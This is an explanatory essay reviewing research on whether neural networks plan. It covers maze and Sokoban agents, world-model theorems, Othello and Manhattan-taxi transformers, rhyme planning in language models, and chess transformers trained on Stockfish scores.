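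Suppose a developer trains a recurrent network on millions of mazes with four exits. In each maze, the network learns the prizes, visits the later forks again after something has changed, and then makes one choice from the start. Training rewards good first turns. The finished network might have learned to work out all the routes, or it might have learned to turn toward the side where it last saw the largest prize. A network using this rule turns right when the prize at exit 3 or exit 4 rises to 9, and when the pairs of exits change places, since the 4 is now on the right. It passes both of the tests that the successor representation failed. It goes wrong only when a prize of 2 appears at the right-hand fork, because it compares 4 with 3 without adding the 2 to the 3.

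The developer could include such cases in training too, and the network might then learn to remember the best total on each side. That rule would be hard to distinguish from planning, because a planner needs the same totals at the first fork. Training on many variants can teach a network to plan as well as to react, so a pass after such training is weaker evidence of planning, but it is not evidence against it.

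Experimenters can make a behavioural test somewhat more informative by withholding a whole kind of change from training, not just particular mazes. For example, they could train a network only on changes to the prizes, then test it with a closed corridor or a one-way door. A planner whose model can represent a closed corridor should adjust on the first attempt, while a network that always heads for the largest prize would go toward an exit it can no longer reach. The experimenters also need to check that the network can notice and remember the closure, because otherwise a failure may come from perception or memory.

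The same caution applies to people and rats, on a smaller scale. In a two-step experiment, the choice after the first surprise is a cleaner test than the choice after the two-hundredth, but one choice is far too little data for the statistics. A language model's training data may also include descriptions of Tolman's mazes and the two-step task, along with the right answers. Changing the story from rats and corridors to, say, clerks and offices would make a published answer harder to recall, but the model would still have whatever general practice at route problems it got from the rest of its training.

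## Must a planner have a world model?

An animal or a network can respond sensibly to a closed corridor only if it has some information about where corridors lead. In model-based reinforcement learning, this information is a model, and planning means using it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes planning as working out a policy from a goal and a model of the environment. Citing the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, the paper adds that the model is usually a forward model, which predicts one step ahead. By this traditional standard, a system without such a model can't plan, however well it behaves.

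Bush and colleagues set a looser standard for their Sokoban agent, because the predicted consequences can come from any part of the network and take any form.

### Four things called a world model

"World model" is an unclear term. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use it for learned simulators, video generators and models that predict observations and actions together, and some would say that a policy implicitly contains a world model. Four meanings matter for planning, and the table applies each to the maze with four exits, where the prizes are 4, 0, 3 and 0 and the player has always turned left twice.

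| Meaning | Example in the maze | Can it support comparing routes never taken? |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated module | A separate part that the rest of the system calls for predictions | Yes, if it can predict the result of any turn |
| A decodable present state | "The player is at the start" | No, because it doesn't include where a turn leads |
| A next-state function | "Right from the start leads to the right-hand fork", and the same for every other fork and turn | Yes, by chaining predictions |
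| A forecast of one's own future | "In two moves the player will be at exit 1" | No, because it covers only the usual route |

MuZero, a program that plays board games and video games at a superhuman level, has a dedicated module that predicts the next encoded situation from the current one and an action. A network doesn't need a separate module to make such predictions, since the function could be spread across its weights.

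A successor representation can provide a separate forecast for each first action instead of a single forecast, but each one still assumes that the player will behave as usual afterwards.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals has learned a next-state function, in the sense that an experimenter can calculate one from the agent's choices. They assume an environment with at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities and a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other. They also assume that the agent sees the whole situation, takes a goal as an input and never chooses at random.

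A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. The agent must meet each subgoal either immediately, on the next step, or eventually. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 90 per cent as often as an optimal agent.

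In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and she wants to find this figure from the agent alone. She gives the agent the goal of pushing the door ten times, returning after each push. If its first action is to turn left, it succeeds only if the door opens at most *r* times, and if it turns right, only if the door opens more than *r* times.

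A perfect agent takes the better bet. The door has a 35 per cent chance of opening at most 6 times and a 62 per cent chance of opening at most 7 times, so the agent turns right when *r* is 6 or less and left when *r* is 7 or more. The experimenter can work out from this switch that the door opens on between 65 and 74 per cent of pushes. With 100 pushes, the range narrows to between 69.4 and 70.4 per cent. She only needs to see which way the agent first turns for each value of *r*. She can repeat this for every other situation, action and result.

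An imperfect agent may take the worse bet when the two are nearly equal, which makes the switch less exact. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the door, with *n* = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. The bound is about the same for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one, if its goals are 1,000 steps deep. So even an unreliable agent must have learned a lot about its environment if it can pursue long enough goals. But it may know almost nothing about rare transitions. For a transition that happens once in a thousand times, the bound with *n* = 100 and δ = 0.1 is 0.005, which is five times the probability itself.

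The result does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. At *n* = 1 the formula divides by zero, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is perfect only at goals it must reach on the next step. When choosing between two doors, such an agent has to identify which is more likely to open, but not how likely. It makes the same choice whether the better door opens on 70 per cent of pushes or 95.

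They also tested the method on a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can see only in part. For a randomizing agent, δ must be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. In the example with ten pushes, the goal "at most 7" covers 968 sequences of successes and failures, while the newer proof needs only goals that allow two sequences.

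### The map in a lookup table

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. The table of best routes in the small maze shows how large this gap can be. An experimenter who has never seen the maze can find the route to exit 1 by looking up the layout with 9 at exit 1 and 0 everywhere else. If she does the same for the other seven exits, she has the whole map. The machine that follows the table only looks up an entry, without consulting a map.

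This extraction is simpler than the one in the theorem, which doesn't cover the maze because the player can't go back. It also works on the half-total rule, because that rule always reaches the prize when the other seven exits are empty. So the extraction can recover a complete map from a heuristic that often misses the best exit.

Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. That is right if it means that every successful training method must give the agent this information. But that method may still be model-free, and the trained agent may have no separate model. The theorem also covers only agents that accept many goals. It doesn't imply that the DRC or Leela's policy network contains a model, because each has a single kind of goal.

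### ForageWorld's agents

Simmons-Edler and colleagues dispute the view that sophisticated planning requires an explicit world model, because their foraging agents behaved in a planning-like way without one. They mean that the agents had no dedicated module for predicting the environment and were trained with a model-free method. Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean a next-state function that can be recovered from an agent's choices, so the two claims can both be true of the same agent, though they seem opposed.

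Simmons-Edler and colleagues also used linear decoders, a kind of probe, to read an agent's position relative to its starting point from its memory. The decoders did better than chance for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. The agents' memory therefore contains a partial record of the present and a forecast of their own future, but this isn't evidence of a next-state function, because the decoders don't show where an agent would have ended up after a different choice.

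The forecast may also be less impressive than it sounds. An agent near the eastern edge of the arena will probably be further west 50 steps later, so its present position alone predicts something about its future. Without the agents' extra training in reporting their position, the decoders' forecasts were also no better than chance.

These agents don't take goals as inputs, so the theorem can't settle whether they contain a next-state function. An experimenter could train a version that does take goals and then offer it bets about which routes are passable. Even if she recovered an accurate map, she still wouldn't know whether the agent had used it to choose a route.

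### Othello networks

The best-known evidence that a network can learn the state of a world comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small language model trained to continue lists of moves with legal ones, without being given the board. Nonlinear probes could read the board accurately from the network's activations, but linear probes did poorly. Editing the activations to change the board they represented often led the network to predict moves that were legal on the edited board.

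*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the usual objection that a nonlinear probe might have computed the board state rather than read it from the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely answers this objection. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe trained on colours fails. Linear probes trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty" work well, and editing the network's activations along the probes' directions changes the moves it predicts. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a one-layer network.

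*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as updating its representation of the board, then using it to predict the legal moves. This is a world model that affects the output, but the network isn't planning. It learned from random legal games and spreads its probability evenly over good and bad moves. An outside program could feed it each possible move, read the resulting boards with a probe and search through them. The program would then be doing the planning, using the network as its world model.

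### Testing whether a model is coherent

Predicting legal moves is a weak test of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

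They therefore propose two stricter tests. To pass the compression test, a network must allow the same continuations after two different sequences of moves that lead to the same position. To pass the distinction test, it must identify continuations that are legal after only one of two sequences that lead to different positions.

An Othello network trained on random games scored 0.98 out of 1 for compression and found all the distinguishing continuations. One trained on championship games scored 0.00 and found 27 per cent, although the two networks had looked similar on older tests. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 per cent of the championship network's moves with other legal ones, only 66 per cent of its games remained legal throughout, and when they replaced 10 per cent, only 5 per cent did. For the network trained on random games, at least 97 per cent remained legal. Good players probably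 reach a narrow range of positions, so training on their games would do little to teach a network the rest.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The main experiment by Vafa and colleagues used taxi trips on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They trained transformers on routes, each written as a starting point, a destination and the turns between them. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with random variation to imitate traffic, and some from random walks. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97 per cent of new pairs of starting points and destinations.

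The researchers tested for a coherent map by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table gives the compression scores and the percentage of trips that remained valid at different replacement rates.

| Training routes | Compression score | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest, with variation | 0.05 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
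| Random walks | 0.50 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

The drop to 69 per cent implies that most trips with a detour must have failed. The shortest routes in the training data averaged just under 40 turns, so a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn would affect only about a third of such trips. A route planner with an accurate map would have worked out a new route.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from each network's trips. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers passing over other streets. To check whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to correct trips. The map reconstructed from those trips was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were far from having recovered the street map.

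Some of the weakness came from too little training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained an ordinary transformer on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. With 75 per cent of turns replaced, 85 per cent of its trips were valid, and its compression score was 0.65. They trained another transformer to predict its own next activations as well as the next turn, which raised these figures to 95 per cent and 0.71. The extra predictor is a dedicated module that the network needs only during training.

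### A good map and a bad sense of position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the original network trained on random walks and reached a different conclusion about its map. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the network's activations at least 90 per cent of the time. To test whether the network used this information, they edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 tests, the network then chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new position. It never chose that turn without an edit, and chose it in 8 per cent of tests when they inserted a random intersection instead.

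The network also represents the streets. When the researchers inserted an intersection and gave the network a turn, the activation for the correct next intersection grew most in 76.6 per cent of cases. So the network has something close to a next-state function, as well as a representation of the current state.

The network fails because it sometimes misrepresents the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. When the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training, the pattern for its position weakens and another intersection's pattern can replace it. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after each move, the share of trips without an impossible move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the share that succeeded in their detour test rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. This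 supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the detour trips still failed.

The network's failures on the compression test also reflected something other than its map. In all 146 pairs of routes inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the network correctly represented both routes as ending at the same intersection. It lost track of its position when the continuations took it into unfamiliar conditions. Richens and colleagues had allowed for a case like this, noting that an agent might learn a good model but use it too badly for their method to recover it.

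The original criticism still seems right for the network trained on shortest routes. Using the same methods, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections from its activations. The network that found the best routes therefore had a much worse map than the one trained on wandering trips.

### Necessity

If planning means choosing an action because of its predicted consequences, a planner needs predictions that vary with the action. Neither a record of the present nor a single forecast of the planner's own future is enough.

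A planner doesn't need a separate module for its world model. No part of the knockout program takes a position and a turn and returns the next position. Its information about the maze is in the order of its comparisons. For example, it compares exits 1 and 2 because they are behind the same fork. The Sokoban network's extension kernels similarly carry activation to the square where a push would move the box. The traditional requirement could exclude both systems because neither has a part that can be used as a general simulator, but the relaxed requirement includes them because their choices depend on where actions lead.

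A planner doesn't need an accurate model of everything. Using a false map still counts as planning, even if the plans are bad, and a map of one neighbourhood can be enough to plan well there. The network trained on shortest taxi routes isn't a clear example of planning without a map, because it could have produced good routes without planning. It may have combined stretches of route from its training data with a rough estimate of the direction to the destination.

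### Sufficiency

A world model isn't sufficient for planning, even if the network uses it. Othello-GPT uses its model of the board only to tell which moves are legal. The taxi network trained on random walks is a stronger example because it also has a destination and represents where each turn leads.

Beckmann and colleagues found that the network chooses each turn using the taxi's current intersection and a "goal compass", a representation of the direction to the destination. The intersection determines which turns are legal, and the compass favours turns that point toward the destination. When they removed the compass, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. Heading toward the destination along any open street is a heuristic that requires no comparison of routes. The network might also look ahead in some way that they didn't test for.

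One could test this by editing the network so that a street several blocks ahead is closed, on a trip where the closure changes the best next turn. If the network plans with its map, the taxi should turn off early, but if it relies on the compass, the taxi should drive up to the closed street before turning.

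## Does aiming at a future word count as planning?

A language model writes one token at a time, and most of its training rewards it only for predicting the next one. It can still complete a rhyming couplet, where the last word has to rhyme with a word from the line before and the words in between have to make sense. Researchers who study this say that a model plans if it has a representation of a later word and that representation shapes the words before it. This criterion is weaker than the ones applied to games, because the model doesn't have to compare this ending with any other.

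### Predictable futures

Early studies only tried to read later words from a model's activations. In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal, Sun and colleagues used the activations at a single token of GPT-J-6B to predict what the model would write after the next token. At some layers, they matched its later output with more than 48 per cent accuracy. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) applies probes to the prompt, before the model has written anything, to look for general properties of the coming answer, such as its length. It counts successful probing as "response planning". *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures the overlap between a model's computation before an output and later tokens. In models trained on strings from a formal grammar, the overlap was mostly with the next few tokens, but in models trained to find paths it extended much further.

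Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reject this kind of evidence. They imagine a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the model only needs to add two each time. A probe could likewise predict the length of an answer without showing that the model planned it, since a yes-or-no question makes a short answer likely either way. A probe can also read information that the model never uses.

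### Preparing for later words

Because of attention, a transformer's computation at one token may help it with a later one. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways this could happen. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help later, even though it is useless for the next token. In breadcrumbs, the model computes what it needs for the next token, and this happens to help later too.

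The difference comes from training. Let ℓⱼ be the prediction error at token *j*, and θᵢ the weights as the model uses them at token *i*. (The weights are the same at every token, but it helps to label them separately.) Training adjusts the weights using the sum

Σᵢ Σ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, with the inner sum over all *j* ≥ *i*.

The terms with *j* = *i* reward a computation for helping at its own token, and those with *j* > *i* reward it for helping at later tokens. Wu and colleagues trained some networks without the *j* > *i* terms, which they call myopic training. If a myopic network does much worse than an ordinary one, pre-caching matters for the task.

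The first experiment used a task where preparing for later answers should help. The network reads a series of random numbers *x*, each with a switch that is on with probability *p*. It must repeat the current number when the switch is off, and add up sin(10*x*) for the ten previous numbers when the switch is on. Ordinary networks learned to compute sin(10*x*) as each number arrived, although this never helps with the answer due at that point. They did so even at *p* = 0.01, when the chance that a given value will never be needed is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. At that setting, the ordinary network's error was 0.096 and the myopic network's was 1.10, while always answering zero would give an error of 1.26.

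On real text, by contrast, myopic training did little harm to small language models such as GPT-2, which points to breadcrumbs. Pre-caching became noticeable in larger models such as Pythia 2.8B. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2, pre-cached features contributed less than immediately useful features to predictions up to five tokens ahead. It concludes that this look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs rather than implicit planning.

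That conclusion depends on what planning means. The network in the sine task prepares for the future, but its preparation never affects its current output, so it isn't choosing anything to help a later step. By contrast, a model that writes "an" because "accountant" is coming uses the later word to get the next one right. Training on the next token alone would reward this, so Wu and colleagues would class it as breadcrumbs, but Hanna and Ameisen treat it as the standard example of planning. Knowing whether training produced the information about later words by accident doesn't settle whether the model plans.

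### The carrot and the rabbit

The first causal evidence came from researchers at Anthropic in 2025. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the main example. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The Anthropic team studied this example with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that translates a model's activations into many features. Most features are zero at any moment, and ideally each one stands for a single concept.

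Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "habit" much more often and changed the words leading up to it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Injecting a feature for an unrelated word, such as "green", could also make the model end the line with that word.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that in a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a feature for a planned word made the model end its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. In the carrot example, the intervention worked only at the line break. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Nobody outside the company has been able to repeat the whole experiment,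 because the model and the transcoder are private.

This is much better evidence than a successful probe, because in the examples the whole line changed to suit the new ending.

### Two definitions

Hanna and Ameisen based a definition of planning on this result. After reading *n* tokens, a model is planning if it has a representation of a word or concept *t* that meets two conditions.

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output *t* at position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1.
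- Backward planning: it also causes the model to output a context that "licenses" *t*, meaning words that *t* can properly follow.

A model reading "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

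Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, count a feature as evidence of planning if it meets two conditions that a program can largely check. The first is future-token encoding. Each feature adds to the model's activations along a direction W, and multiplying W by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The feature meets the first condition if a future token is among the K highest-scoring tokens. The researchers test the second condition, precursor influence, by subtracting αW from the activations at an early position and letting the model write on from there. The subtraction must change the next token, change at least one token between that and the future token, and remove the future token from the output.

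Hanna and Ameisen expect a good model to complete the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". Suppose the model has an "accountant" feature that is active at "is".

| Condition | What it requires here |
|---|---|
| Forward planning | The feature causes the model to write "accountant" two tokens later |
| Backward planning | The feature also causes it to write "an" and not "a" |
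| Future-token encoding | The feature's direction gives "accountant" one of the highest scores |
| Precursor influence | Subtracting the direction changes "an accountant" to, say, "a bookkeeper" |

The example doesn't meet the last condition as literally worded, because that condition requires a change in a token between the next one and the future one. There is no token between "an" and "accountant", whereas "an experienced accountant" would have one. This is probably an oversight in the wording, since Nainani and colleagues designed their test for longer stretches of text, but it means the simplest example of planning under one definition doesn't meet the other.

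The definitions also differ in what they require of the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen require these words to suit the planned word, while Nainani and colleagues require only that they change when the feature is suppressed. A strong enough intervention will change almost any sentence, so Nainani and colleagues label a case "can't say" if the new text is nonsense. They also use this label if the future token already appears in the prompt, because the model may only be attending to it there.

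Hanna and Ameisen checked two simpler explanations of the "an accountant" result. The first is that the "accountant" feature happens to point in nearly the same direction as the output "an", and so raises its probability directly. When they strengthened the feature while holding all the others fixed, the effect was much weaker than when the others could change, so the feature seems to work partly through other features that determine the article. The second is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. They consider this much less plausible for "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to write "is" before "1". They found planning in that case too.

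### Planning in pieces

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. All five chose "a" in over 80 per cent of the cases where it was right. Only the largest did equally well with "an". The two smallest always chose "a", and the models with four and eight billion weights fell in between.

On the counting task, the smaller models could often work out the answer but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog". The two middle models had planning features, but far fewer were active when the models failed than when they succeeded. Multiplying the planning features by five made these models much better when the right answer was "an", while multiplying random features didn't help. Neither strengthening nor removing the planning features had much effect when the right answer was "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default and a model needs to plan only to override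 it.

Rhyming couplets gave weaker results. The largest model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the original second line and from the second line written under the intervention, then had the model complete each while still steering it toward the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme equally often in both, so the changed words in the altered line didn't lead to the new ending any better than the original words did.

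The features suggest that the models can rhyme without preparing for it, by detecting near the end of the second line that the line is almost over, then attending back to the end of the first line to retrieve the sound they need. In a minority of couplets, the largest model also had an active feature for a particular word slightly before writing it, such as "night" before "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen used features like this to steer prose stories, larger models more often wrote a phrase that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream", but this happened in few outputs.

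Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models have "piecemeal planning abilities", with separate mechanisms for separate tasks. A model probably learns to plan where the task is common and planning noticeably reduces its training error. Training may put little pressure on a model to plan, because the model always receives the correct previous token. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. They suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure to plan.

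Nainani and colleagues also found planning in some tasks but not others. They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which generated "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both of their conditions. Features for sounds and for phrases like "had to grab" seemed to combine only at the last word. They call this late combination improvisation.

The researchers then examined 60 short programming tasks that the same model could solve. In one, it had to arrange digits to form the largest possible number, and it started its program with the word "digits". A feature for "sort" was active just before it wrote that word. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model started with "max_num =" instead, never sorted the digits and failed the tests. In other tasks, or at other points in the same task, it improvised. The versions of the model with and without instruction training both planned,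 but the one without it did worse on the tasks that involved planning.

### Where the rhyme is stored

Maar and colleagues give a different answer about how large a model has to be to plan. They tested 23 models and describe implicit planning as universal, starting from one billion weights. To steer a model toward a new rhyme, they averaged its activations over many lines with that rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token while the model wrote. They used either the last word of the first line or the line break, whichever worked better. This produced the new rhyme about as often as the models normally rhymed. To test for backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to finish what was left. In every model, the original rhyme came back more often than chance.

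Both results could be explained without planning. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line may only change which sound the model later looks up. And a first line ending in "night" may lead to a second line about darkness, which makes "light" a likely ending even if the model isn't aiming at it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked more closely at where the rhyme is stored. In ordinary text, their probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. In couplets, where the rhyme was also about eight tokens away, the probes did far better, and in the largest model of each family they could read the rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced one token's activations, in all layers, with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model switched to the other poem's rhyme.

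| Model | Last word of first line replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 12 billion weights | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75 | 2 |

Only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma used the information the probes had found at the line break. About halfway through its layers, control of the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break. Replacing the output of just five attention heads there produced the other rhyme in 57 per cent of lines, while replacing everything at the best single layer produced it in 63 per cent. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 lines each.

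The experiment shows where the model stores the rhyme, which is only part of what both definitions require. Gemma may store only a sound at the line break, without choosing a word. The other models could still plan by going back to the rhyming word before each new token and using it to choose a token that leads toward the rhyme. Testing for this would require looking at the words in the middle of the line, but Ma and Rui counted final rhymes.

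### An inert line break

Jacopin tested how far Anthropic's result extends to small open models, using four with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. He separated three claims: that the intervention works at only one position, that this position is the line break, and that features for the planned word are active there.

The first claim held up. He tried 444 combinations of a prompt and an injected word, and 247 had a detectable effect. In all 247, the effect was strongest at the last token of the prompt, directly before the rhyme. Random features also had their strongest effect there, though it was far smaller. So the position mainly shows where an intervention most affects the next token, which tells us little about planning.

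Only the rhyming word was missing from those prompts, so the model had nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the prompts off at the line break and let the models write the whole line. With one transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the injected word but keeps the original rhyme.

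His last test, which didn't use features, compared pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, where they had different rhymes. He replaced all of Gemma's activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from the other poem. The model switched to the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the swap, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). The test could have detected a rate of 1.4 per cent. The activations at the line break did differ between the two poems, so they contained some information about the ending, but Gemma didn't use it to choose the rhyme. However, the original rhyming word was still in the prompt, and the model could attend to it directly. The test therefore rules out a plan stored only at the line break, but not one that the model builds from the rhyming word as it writes.

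Jacopin calls his result a boundary condition, not a refutation. By his estimate, Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than his models. Ma and Rui's results fit the idea that size matters, though their result for a 70-billion-weight Llama shows that size alone isn't enough. Jacopin also found his features differently from Anthropic's researchers, who started from a finished line and traced back to the features that had caused it. He searched for features whose output directions matched rhyming words, which is more likely to find features for writing a word immediately. The swap avoids this problem, but he could run it only on Gemma, because Llama 3.2 1B rarely managed the rhyme scheme that the swap needed.

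These results also correct his earlier work. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), first released in April, claimed to replicate Anthropic's planning site in two small models. In a note added in July, he explains that the site was the last token of the prompt and that the line break has no effect in these models. He also withdraws some reported feature activations because the program had read them from the wrong point in the network. The September paper is a follow-up that uses much of the same setup, so the two don't count as independent evidence.

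Jacopin uses "prolepsis" to mean that a model commits to an answer in its early layers, attention heads carry the answer forward, and no later layer corrects it. The April paper also says that Llama and Gemma both "search" but only Gemma "commits". The evidence is that possible rhyming words appear in Llama's middle layers and then fade, while in Gemma they last until the output. Like the changing answers that Cui and Ye observed, this pattern doesn't show that either model evaluated anything.

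### One ending or several?

Claude 3.5 Haiku had more than a single stored answer at the line break. It had at least two endings available, "rabbit" and "habit", and when researchers suppressed "rabbit", it used "habit" instead. But a search that generates and evaluates options would also need to score each ending by how well it would work out. Retrieval could produce the same result without that step. "Grab it" might activate words with the right sound, "carrot" might strengthen "rabbit", and the strongest word would then guide the line. Anthropic's interventions show that the selected word influences the line, but not how the model selects it.

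Several candidates can even affect the next word without competing. Suppose a model expects "accountant" with probability 0.6, "bookkeeper" with 0.3 and "auditor" with 0.1. The right probability for "an" is then

P(an) = P(accountant) + P(auditor) = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7.

A good next-word predictor must compute something close to this sum. All three nouns contribute to it, but the model has only added up its predictions, without evaluating whether one noun is better than another. Finding several future words in the activations is therefore weak evidence of search.

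When a model selects "accountant" in advance and writes "an" because of it, it plans in the same sense as a network that traces a path back from the target on a star graph. Its choice of the current word depends on a later word, but it needs to consider only one candidate for that later word.

To test whether a model compares possible endings, an experimenter could add a rule that makes one ending harder to reach without changing its sound or its connection with the topic. She might ask for a second line without the words "a" or "the", which makes "rabbit" an awkward ending but leaves "nab it" easy. If the model retrieves endings by sound and topic, "rabbit" should still be the strongest candidate at the line break. If it works out what each ending would require, "nab it" should be stronger before the model writes the first word. A learned rule about nouns and articles might produce the same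 shift, so she would need to try several unrelated restrictions, including some that are unlikely to have appeared in its training data.

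## Strong chess without a search program: has search been removed or absorbed?

Some chess programs play better than any person and can score any position by searching ahead from it. Researchers can train a network on one program's scores and see how much of that program's skill the network acquires. No equivalent program exists that can work out the best ending for any given couplet.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind achieved strong chess play without a search program. Their study first appeared as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, which suggests that the search has gone. Its later title, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, suggests that the search took place in advance.

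### Fifteen billion labels

The researchers extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess. Stockfish 16 then scored every legal move in each position, searching for 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion scores, which would have taken 8,864 days, or about 24 years, to compute one after another.

Each score is a percentage chance of winning. Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and the researchers converted *c* centipawns by the formula

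win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 *c*)),

so an advantage of one pawn is worth about 59 per cent. They divided the percentages into 128 bins and trained transformers to predict the right bin. The largest had 270 million weights in 16 layers.

They compared three prediction targets:

- With action values, the network receives a position and a move, and predicts the score of that move.
- With state values, it receives only a position and predicts the score of the position.
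- With behavioural cloning, it receives a position and predicts the move that Stockfish scored highest.

Among small networks trained on the same games, those that predicted action values played best, rated 235 points above those that predicted state values and 492 above those trained by cloning. But they also had more training examples, because each position supplies about 30 action values and only one state value or best move. With equal numbers of examples, action and state values performed about equally well, and cloning was still about 250 points behind, probably because the name of the best move carries less information than a score.

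The main networks used action values. The table compares them with other programs in a tournament and on 10,000 Lichess puzzles. On the Elo scale, a player rated *d* points higher than an opponent is expected to score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, which is 64 per cent for 100 points and 91 per cent for 400.

| Player | External tree search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved (%) |
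|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million weights | No | 2025 | 88.9 |
| Transformer, 136 million | No | 2259 | 94.5 |
| Transformer, 270 million | No | 2299 | 95.4 |
| Leela's policy network | No | 2292 | 88.6 |
| Leela's value network | No | 2418 | 95.9 |
| AlphaZero, 400 search steps per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6 |
| Leela, 400 search steps per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6 |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | Yes | 2711 | 99.8 |

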